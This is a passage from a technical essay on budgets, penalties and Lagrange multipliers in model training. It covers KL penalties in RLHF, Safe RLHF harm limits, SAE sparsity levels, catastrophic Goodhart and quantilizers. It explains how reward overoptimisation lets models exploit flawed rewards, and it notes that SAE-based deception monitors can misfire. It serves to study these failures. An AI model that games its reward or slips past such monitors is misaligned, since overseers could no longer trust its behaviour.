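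Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Tripling every reward therefore has almost no effect, which solves the problem in the second row of the earlier table. The drawback is that small differences can count as much as large ones. If half the responses in a group score 0.50 and the rest 0.51, the training updates are almost the same as if the scores were 0 and 1, and the KL penalty has to counteract the same pressure away from the starting model.

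A KL penalty doesn't always measure distance from the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains its GRPO baseline from scratch in some experiments, so there is no meaningful starting point to preserve. There it uses a coefficient of 0.04 on the distance from the model that generated the current batch, which limits each update but not the total drift. With the coefficient at zero, training collapsed and errors increased when the reward came only at the end of a task. The same project used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems, so a developer who copied either number without checking its context could be off by a factor of forty.

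Other researchers make the coefficient adaptive. *expo* (2026) replaces GRPO's fixed coefficient with adaptive regulation of the KL term, as part of an effort to encourage exploration. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the coefficient for each pair of responses. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as c · ln(π*/ρ) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO then treats c · ln(π/ρ) as the model's estimate of the reward and fits it to human preferences.

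The standard method uses one c throughout. Lee and colleagues argue that this can give poor results, because the KL penalty stands in for a limit on distance and the right limit may differ between examples. For each pair, they estimate how well the model would separate the preferred response from the rejected one if c were slightly lower or higher. If the separation improves steadily as c falls, they use the lower value for that pair, and if it improves steadily as c rises, they use the higher one. Otherwise they leave c unchanged. They then average c over the batch to get the starting value for the next step. Their method needs no extra passes through the model, and it beat ordinary DPO and most of its variants on general chat benchmarks.

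Unlike the controller of Ziegler and colleagues, this kind of adaptation adjusts the coefficient to separate good responses from bad ones, without aiming for any particular distance from the starting model. An adaptive coefficient therefore does not guarantee that a model will stay within a KL budget.

Some developers drop the KL term altogether. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and mathematics reasoning, did so because its two H100 GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the model in training and the reference model. It still restrained each update with a form of clipping. Lambert distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers. The case for a penalty is weaker for *Aryabhata 2* than in RLHF because its reward is an accuracy score multiplied by a format score, so there is no learned reward model to overoptimise. A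 model may still find ways to exploit the checks.

These are mostly research projects, and a lack of memory on two GPUs is weak evidence of how the largest developers train their models. A developer who leaves out the penalty can still set a budget, because anyone who has kept the starting model can measure the distance after training.

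## Harm and reward limits in language model training

A limit on KL divergence controls how far a language model moves from its starting point, but not how harmful its responses are. Developers can limit harm more directly by training a second model to score responses for harm and capping the average score. The same methods can limit scores for helpfulness or quality. In each case the limit applies to the output of a trained network, so a limit of 0 or −3 is harder to interpret than a limit of 50 features.

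### Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues designed their rectified penalty to replace Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safe RLHF* as the first method to bring constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so annotators who give one overall ranking have to trade off helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators label each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, and then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single ranking.

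A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit, but they applied it to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it for each response.

The Lagrange multiplier λ follows an unusual rule:

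new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit).

Using the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to change. With α = 0.01, as in the first round of training, and a cost 5 above the limit, the multiplier takes about 10 updates to go from 1 to 2 and about 180 to go from 0.1 to 1. A multiplier that has shrunk while the model was safe will therefore grow slowly if the model becomes harmful again.

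Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they collected new rankings and retrained both scoring models. From the second round, they also wrote prompts to draw out harmful responses. The share of test responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

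These numbers are mainly of historical interest, since Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2023. They also don't isolate the multiplier's effect, because the prompts, rankings and scoring models changed between rounds too.

Dai and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, in which they trained models to maximise reward minus a fixed coefficient times cost. They used coefficients of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. Coefficients of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and coefficients of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. The values were too far apart to reveal a good coefficient between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so the experiment doesn't show whether Safe RLHF's multiplier helped because it changed during training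 or because it found a better value.

### Targets for reward models

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) cap each reward at the point where it no longer tracks quality, to try to prevent the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Overoptimisation is harder to prevent with several reward models, because each may stop being useful at a different point.

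They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's wording matches the person's line. The other is 1 if a classifier judges that the model's line and the person's have the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise. As their measure of true quality, they averaged six text statistics, three for similarity to the person's line and three for diversity. They chose these statistics because they peak and then fall as the two rewards rise, and didn't intend them to represent human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can stop at a peak, but not whether people would like the results.

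They found the peak in four steps:

1. Train five models on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, with no KL penalty.
2. Record both rewards and the quality score throughout training.
3. Fit a curved surface that predicts quality from the two rewards, ignoring regions with little data.
4. Take the surface's highest point, which was a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two peaks found by looking at each reward separately. None of the ten runs had reached that pair, so its quality was a prediction.

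Moskovitz and colleagues then tried several ways of turning these values into constraints.

| Method | What training optimises | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | At or below its target |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | At or above its target |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | Equal to its target |

Only All-PPO treats the targets as caps, and it did worse than the other two methods. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, and in one example run All-PPO's multipliers and rewards swung widely. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reverse the usual objective and constraint by keeping the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring enough reward, so raising the rewards further brings no benefit in training. ξ-PPO did slightly better than μ-PPO, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its target under μ-PPO.

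To keep the multipliers stable, a function limits each one to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for ξ-PPO, which sometimes has to push a reward down. The KL term gets a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two limited multipliers. If the model can't reach its targets, both multipliers approach 1 and the weight on the KL term approaches zero. Training then optimizes the rewards with almost nothing keeping the model near its starting point. Raising both targets by 10% caused this, and quality fell. Lowering them by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off lower. The targets therefore have to be fairly accurate.

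μ-PPO and ξ-PPO both beat ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights. The comparison was fair on tuning, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights after ten runs, the same number they used to find the targets. The constraints therefore didn't save any tuning in this experiment, but they gave better results and held up better when training lasted three times as long.

All of these methods need the true quality score, which in practice would mean asking people to rate responses throughout the ten search runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a method that needs less training because it searches for the targets during a single run. It trains the model towards a pair of targets, measures quality there, and uses the Nelder-Mead search algorithm to choose the next pair, abandoning any pair that takes more than an eighth of the run. This took 256,000 training steps, compared with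 about 1.4 million for ten full-length search runs and a final run. The method performed well, although one search stopped at a lower peak. They caution that GPT-2 could reach only a small range of targets, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair.

### Training on comparisons collected in advance

Safe RLHF has to train three models: the reward model, the cost model and the language model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce this to two by building on DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They first train a language model on the helpfulness rankings alone. Let h(y) be the probability this model gives to response y, and π(y) the probability under the final model. If β is the KL coefficient, the best final model for a given multiplier λ satisfies

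cost of y = (β / λ) · ln(h(y) / π(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

The final model should therefore shift probability from more harmful responses to less harmful ones for each prompt, compared with the helpful model. Training fits the right-hand side to people's judgments of which of two responses is more harmful.

Du and colleagues tried fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an adaptive version. The adaptive version starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2, measures its harm with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released, and adjusts the multiplier over 20 further training steps, which takes less than an hour. Du and colleagues report that, on prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, the fixed versions with multipliers of 2 to 4 beat most earlier methods and the adaptive version did better still. The third-round Safe RLHF model did better than both, but they say it needed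 eight GPUs, while the fixed versions fit on one.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, also learn from a fixed set of comparisons, but their experiment reverses the limit by maximising a learned safety score while keeping a learned helpfulness score above a minimum. They used about 74,000 prompts for training and 7,000 for testing. Each prompt has two existing responses, and the policy only chooses a probability for each, so they can calculate the best policy exactly for any multiplier.

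| Average score | Starting policy, training prompts | Final policy, training prompts | Final policy, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness (minimum −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Shortfall in helpfulness | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The multiplier method almost exactly met the minimum, and safety also improved. But the experiment didn't train a language model to generate text, and it measured the shortfall with the same learned score that the method optimised.

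Latham and Moharrami also describe a version that allows for errors in that score. It raises the minimum by the largest error the score is likely to have, so that the true average meets the original minimum with high probability. If there are too few comparisons to show that any policy can do this, it reports failure instead of returning a policy. The guarantee assumes that true helpfulness is a weighted sum of known features of the text. Their experiment didn't use this version.

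### A guarantee for the final model

The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues applies to a model picked at random from all rounds of training, a form of the averaged guarantee described earlier. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that developers release the last model, and seek a guarantee for that model.

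A simple game shows how simultaneous gradient steps can move away from a solution. One player changes x to raise x · y while the other changes y to lower it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle the solution and move about 0.5% further from it each round. After 1,000 rounds, they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In RLHF, the KL term damps the policy's side of this motion, but the multiplier has no such damping.

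The remedy, called an optimistic update, has each side anticipate the other:

1. Take a trial step with the policy, using the previous round's trial multiplier.
2. Take a trial step with the multiplier, using the previous round's trial policy.
3. Go back to the policy and multiplier from before the trial steps, and take the real steps using the new trial values.

In the simple game, this moves the players about 0.5% closer to the solution each round, so after 1,000 rounds they are at about 1/160 of their starting distance, but it requires two policy updates per round instead of one.

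Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the constrained optimum if training can choose the output probabilities directly and some policy is strictly within every limit. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy gets close to the optimum. How close depends on how accurately training estimates the updates and how well the network can represent the best policy. Developers can't easily measure either for a large language model, so the theorem gives them a reason to expect stable training but doesn't tell them how close a particular model is to the optimum.

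### Choosing the multiplier after training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a multiplier only to choose among its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the multiplier from a small set of prompts, with several sampled answers to each. For any candidate multiplier λ, it weights each answer by

exp((helpfulness − λ · harm) / β)

and estimates the average harm from the weighted answers. Average harm never rises as λ rises, so a halving search quickly finds the value that meets the limit, and the same sampled answers serve for every λ. The developer then adds the calibrated score to an existing method for selecting answers.

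The paper says this solves the average-harm problem for best-of-n sampling. But the weights describe a policy that picks answers at random, while best-of-n takes the highest-scoring answer, and the two can behave very differently. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often. One is harmful, with helpfulness 2 and harm 1, and the other scores 0 on both. With β = 1 and a limit of 0.3 on average harm, the calibrated multiplier is about 2.85, so the safe answer scores higher. Best-of-10 then picks the harmful answer only if all ten samples are harmful, about once in 1,000 prompts. If the limit is 0.7, the multiplier is about 1.15 and the harmful answer scores higher, so best-of-10 picks it almost every time and exceeds the limit. Averaging over many prompts should soften this effect, but a developer would still need to measure the harm of the chosen answers.

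For methods that steer the model one token at a time, the paper calls the multiplier a heuristic. It also warns that the calibration may fail if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set.

### Tuning the limit instead of the coefficient

The case for constraints assumes that a developer knows the right limit before training, but the language model experiments often don't fit this description. Du and colleagues set their cost limit to 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They report these results for four limits:

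| Cost limit | Average cost on test prompts | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Training used one cost model and testing used another, so the table doesn't show whether the models met their limits. It does show that the results were sensitive to the limit. Raising it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised helpfulness by 5.7 points, more than twice the effect of raising it from 1.4 to 1.495. With only one result for each limit, some of this may be noise. Even if none of it is, a developer couldn't have picked 1.495 in advance.

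The table also seems to conflict with the claim that the adaptive version works better. In a separate test with the same prompts and scoring models, a fixed multiplier of 3 gave an average cost of −10.60 and helpfulness of 0.14, both much better than the results at the chosen limit.

The other limits also depend partly on judgment or search. Dai and colleagues used a cost limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Moskovitz and colleagues searched for their targets using the true quality score. Latham and Moharrami set their minimum 70% of the way from the starting policy's helpfulness to the highest helpfulness available from the given responses, and they say this minimum isn't an externally calibrated standard.

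If a developer tries several limits and keeps the one with the best trade-off, the limit serves the same purpose as a penalty coefficient. The multiplier is still somewhat useful because it can keep the average score near the chosen level when the language model or the prompts change. But this depends on a given score keeping the same meaning, and developers often retrain the scoring model too, as Dai and colleagues did in every round.

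### When a limit on a learned score means something

Comparisons alone can't give a score a meaningful zero. Suppose a cost model gives two responses scores of 1 and −1. Under the standard model of preferences, the difference of 2 means that people will judge the first response more harmful about 88% of the time. Scores of 11 and 9 would lead to the same prediction. But under a limit of 0, the response scored −1 is acceptable, while those scored 11 and 9 are both rejected. Latham and Moharrami explain that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so collecting more comparisons can't fix this.

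One solution is to set the limit relative to the starting model, for example by requiring the average harm score to fall by 2. The arbitrary amounts added to the scores then cancel out. But a model that starts out very harmful could meet this limit and still be unsafe.

The best reply to the objection comes from the design of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues train their cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings. For a response with cost C, the labels add this term to the loss:

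−ln σ(C) if annotators labelled it unsafe, or −ln σ(−C) if they labelled it safe,

where σ(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C)). This term pushes σ(C) towards the probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe. A cost of 0 then means 50%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. The limit now says something about human judgments, which other people can check by collecting labels of their own.

On this reading, a response exactly at the limit of 1.495 would have about an 82% chance of being unsafe, if the cost model's scores are taken at face value. Du and colleagues measured cost during training with a model that Dai and colleagues had trained on safety labels. Few developers would defend such a limit as a safety requirement, though it may be convenient for optimisation.

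Even with the labels, the scale is only approximate. The cost models classified responses correctly 96% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the later ones. The scores also depend on the rankings and, from the second round, on a penalty that Dai and colleagues added for large scores, so a cost of −3 may not correspond to exactly 5%.

Averaging causes a larger problem, as it does with agents' costs. If 70% of a model's responses have a cost of −6 and 30% have a cost of 4, the average is −3, even though the 30% are probably unsafe.

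A developer can avoid relying on the cost score's scale by starting from an outside requirement, for example that annotators should label no more than 2% of responses harmful. The developer can then adjust the limit on the cost score until the model meets that requirement according to fresh human labels. This still takes several attempts, but the 2% stays fixed, whereas if the developer adjusts the limit until the trade-off looks good, the acceptable amount of harm can change with every attempt.

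## Does meeting the budget secure what it stands for?

Training can meet a limit exactly and still produce a model without the property the developer wanted. For example, capping a learned harm score helps little if the scoring model treats refusals as unsafe. The developer may have picked the wrong level or the wrong quantity, and either way, choosing between a hard limit, a multiplier and a penalty may hardly matter. The usual level of L0 in sparse autoencoders seems to be wrong, while the problem with KL divergence is more the quantity itself.

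### A count that is too low

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice. A low L0 leaves fewer features to interpret and a high L0 reconstructs the activations better, so they pick a value in between. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether some values are incorrect. They built artificial activations from 50 known orthogonal features, with random correlations and an average of 11 active at once, then trained SAEs with L0 fixed at 5, 11 and 18.

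With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every entry in its dictionary was a mixture of several features. The mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true features limited to the same L0. Training therefore hadn't failed to optimise its objective, since mixing features gave a lower error under that limit than using the true ones.

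A small example from the paper's proof shows why. Suppose there are two features, each with strength 1 when active. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE may use only one dictionary entry per input.

| Direction of the entry | Error when the first is alone | Error when both are active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
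| The first feature | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 of the first plus 0.4 of the second | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed entry represents neither feature, but it cuts the average error by more than half. The researchers prove that the same pressure exists with any number of features. If some inputs have more active features than the limit allows, tilting an entry slightly away from its true feature lowers the error.

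They also ran a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2. They started the SAE at the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the dictionary entries for those four each picked up some of it, and when it tended not to occur with them, they picked up a negative amount. Without correlation there was no mixing. The proof doesn't quite fit these results, because its formula always predicts positive mixing. This is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's bias, a constant added to every reconstruction. The bias can account for an excluded feature's average contribution, so mixing can reduce the error only by capturing departures from that average.

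Mixed entries are a problem for anyone who relies on SAE features for safety. A monitor that tracks a "deception" feature might react to whatever tends to accompany deception in the training text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that steering a model with a mixed entry pushes it towards combinations of concepts that may never occur together. Their result also weakens the usual comparison of SAEs by reconstruction error at the same L0, because anyone using it at an L0 of 5 would reject the correct dictionary.

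### Finding the right level

Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many of the entries at an L0 of 18 were still correct. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and came down gradually to 11 learned the true features, while one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

A developer who is unsure how much damage a robot should be allowed to do can set a low limit on damage and lose only reward, but setting a low L0 to be safe spoils every feature. L0 therefore needs a target, or at least a floor, because a cap of "at most 11" would also accept an SAE that uses 5.

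Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary entries. Entries for unrelated features should have a similarity near zero, but if two entries each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity is 0.09. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at an L0 of 11.

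The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 entries for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6. A developer who reuses an L0 from a smaller dictionary can therefore hit that target exactly and still have an L0 that is too low.

In the similarity test on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which checks how well a handful of SAE features can predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks, worked best at around the same L0. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 under 100. The comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B described earlier used L0s of 16, 32 and 64, so those SAEs may have met their targets and still mixed their features.

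The figure of 200 is rough. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0s, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test mainly for ruling out values that are too low. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some entries seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests the limit was too low for some features and too high for others.

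The test also requires the tuning that a fixed count was supposed to avoid, because the developer has to train SAEs at many L0s and compare them. The researchers tried to automate this by adjusting L0 during training to minimise similarity. This method worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Similarity responds slowly to a change in L0, so the method easily overshoots, much as a Lagrange multiplier does. An overshoot can permanently damage the SAE, which may not recover from a period with too few features.

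SAEs trained with a penalty have the same problem when their L0 comes out too low. But the penalty had an advantage in the artificial setting, where the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE stayed close to 11 over a wide range of coefficients. The earlier rule for a penalty per active feature may explain why. If an input has three features of strength 3 and everything else is below 0.1, any penalty between 0.01 and 9 keeps exactly three. If the next input has five strong features, the same penalty keeps five, so the developer doesn't have to know how many strong features each input has.

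This result depends on a clear gap between real features and noise, which language models may not have. On Gemma 2 2B, the coefficients in the earlier comparison gave L0s from 16 to 64, with no sign of settling near 200. Still, the result is a case where a fixed penalty coefficient led to the right L0, while a fixed L0 would have had to be right from the start.

### What a budget of one nat permits

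KL divergence is an average, so a small value can come from a slight change to every response or a drastic change to a few. Suppose there is a class of harmful responses that the starting model gives with total probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Training produces a model that gives them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. If α is the new probability of the class and q the old one, the divergence is

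α · ln(α / q) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (1 − q)).

For α = 0.01 and q = e⁻¹⁰⁰, this is 0.94 nats. The log probability ratio is about 95 for each harmful response, but only 1% of responses are harmful, so they add about 0.95 to the average. A budget of 1 nat therefore allows the model to do something in 1% of its responses that its starting model would in practice never do.

(The probability here has to be that of the whole class. Any particular response of a hundred words may be just as unlikely, simply because there are so many ways to write a hundred words.)

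Lowering the budget reduces the problem without removing it. A budget of 0.1 nats still allows the harmful class about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for a budget of 6 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues used for descriptive stories. Gao, Schulman and Hilton raised the same concern, warning that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

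Whether training would use the budget this way depends on the reward. In an extreme case, the reward is mistakenly 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others. The best policy within a budget of 1 nat then gives harmful responses about 1.1% of the time. Under a fixed KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by only e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which leaves their probability at around e⁻⁹⁰. The coefficient would have to fall to about 0.0105 before they reached 1.1%, and a controller targeting 1 nat would keep lowering it to that value.

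If all rewards lie within a range R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient c can't raise the probability of any response by a factor of more than exp(R / c) over the reference model. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy. A fixed penalty therefore limits how far training can promote a very rare response, as long as rewards are bounded and training gets near the optimum, while a KL budget sets no such limit.

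### Rewards with extreme errors

Without a bound on the reward, the penalty can fail as well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Whether the penalty fails depends on the tail of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

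They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence. The construction shifts a small share of the responses to ones with rewards above a high threshold t. If the share is 10/t, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The table gives the KL divergence for two example distributions, one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed.

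| Threshold t | Share moved above t | KL if the chance of exceeding t is t⁻³ | KL if the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain takes fewer nats as the threshold rises, because extreme rewards aren't rare enough to offset the shrinking share. With the light tail, the number of nats required stays near 10, and the minimum for a gain of 10 is about 7.6.

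If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero can't have much more utility than the starting model. So the reward can grow without limit while the model gets no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

This result holds for both caps and penalties, since the objective has no maximum under any KL cap above zero or with any finite penalty coefficient. But the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a penalty, training would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about caps and adaptive targets. They argue that once the divergence can't grow, training can keep raising the reward by making rare errors more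 extreme, and may give up ordinary quality to do so. They base this on an informal model and haven't proved it.

More encouragingly, they also prove that if the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. They expect the independence assumption to fail in practice. Whatever makes a reward model greatly overrate a response may also make that response bad.

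To see which result applies, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for the Llama texts looked roughly like a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were also light-tailed.

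Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. Using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So for this reward model, the search found no way to reach extreme rewards with little KL divergence.

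The evidence is limited to two small, old models, and a stronger search might find higher scores. Light-tailed rewards also don't rule out overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in their own models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because error and utility were dependent, or because those reward models had heavier tails.

A developer can prevent the catastrophic case by bounding the reward, but some true rewards are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

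### Capping the probability ratio

A developer who worries about rare, drastic changes can instead limit the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. If no ratio may exceed 100, the probability of the harmful class can rise from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most 100 · e⁻¹⁰⁰.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), apply this idea to agents. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top share q rather than taking the best action. With q = 0.01, it samples from the top 1%, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

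The guarantee takes one line to prove. If every action's probability grows by a factor of at most 1/q, the expected value of any non-negative cost also grows by at most that factor, so the developer doesn't need to know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more expected utility under the same guarantee.

A ratio cap of M keeps KL divergence at or below ln M, but a KL cap doesn't limit the ratio. The table shows the highest probability a harmful class can reach under each cap.

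| Starting probability of harm | Highest under a KL budget of 1 nat | Highest under a ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.1% | Below 10⁻⁴¹ |

The ratio cap protects far better than the KL budget against harms that the starting model almost never causes, even though a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats and would exceed that budget. A ratio cap of 100 guarantees little or nothing against harms that are already fairly common.

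Best-of-n sampling also caps the ratio. It can return a response only if that response is among the n samples, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound and not the exact value. If a model has only two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. For best-of-6 the bound is 0.96 nats, so it meets the 1-nat budget, like the model in the earlier example, but it gives the harmful class a probability of at most 6 · e⁻¹⁰⁰.

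The cap loosens as n grows, and errors in the reward model then do more damage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used an imperfect reward model to choose answers to school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose with n and then fell.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a method that draws N responses, ranks them by reward and picks one at random from the top 1/M. This is in effect a quantilizer, and it keeps the ratio at about M however many responses the developer draws.

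They compare its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the starting model, with that of any better policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

M · ε + E + 1/N.

Here ε is the share of pairs of ordinary responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. E measures how much of the better policy cannot be reached because it requires ratios above M. If ε is 0.1%, the first term is 1 percentage point for M = 10 and 10 points for M = 100.

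E is the loss caused by the cap. Suppose the ideal policy always gives an excellent answer that the starting model finds once in 1,000 attempts. With a ratio cap of 100, the model can give that answer at most 10% of the time. The cap limits rare brilliant proofs as well as rare disasters, and much of reinforcement learning is meant to make models do things they could rarely do before. Sriraman and Block note that M still needs tuning, and they expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-N in most cases where performance doesn't need to hold up as N grows.

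Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee for quantilizers requires a limit on how good the unmeasured part of the outcome can be. Suppose half of the human demonstrations have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. The demonstrations look acceptable because the average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. If the unmeasured part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

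Carey also tested quantilizers on two simple control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed reward. Agents that maximised the flawed reward did badly on the true one, and quantilizers beat them in all three tasks. On a hopping robot, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory provides a guarantee. The agents only approximated quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

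Someone still has to choose q and the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a dial that seems to improve performance as the developer turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, average utility returns to where it started as the minimum reward for selecting a response rises. Under those conditions, making q smaller would loosen the guarantee and, past some point, bring no benefit.

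The cap also needs to apply to the right unit. If a language model may make each token up to 10 times as likely, the ratio for a 44-token response can reach 10⁴⁴, enough to raise the response's probability from e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

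### Correcting a wrong budget

Someone who favours budgets can accept all of this and still argue that a wrong budget is easier to correct than a wrong coefficient, because people can see the limit a budget sets but can't tell from a coefficient what level will result, as in the earlier gate search.

The SAE case partly supports this reply. L0 means the same thing in every SAE, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could survey public SAEs and conclude that most have too few active features. A list of penalty coefficients would not have let them do this. The correction is also simple, since a developer can raise k and retrain.

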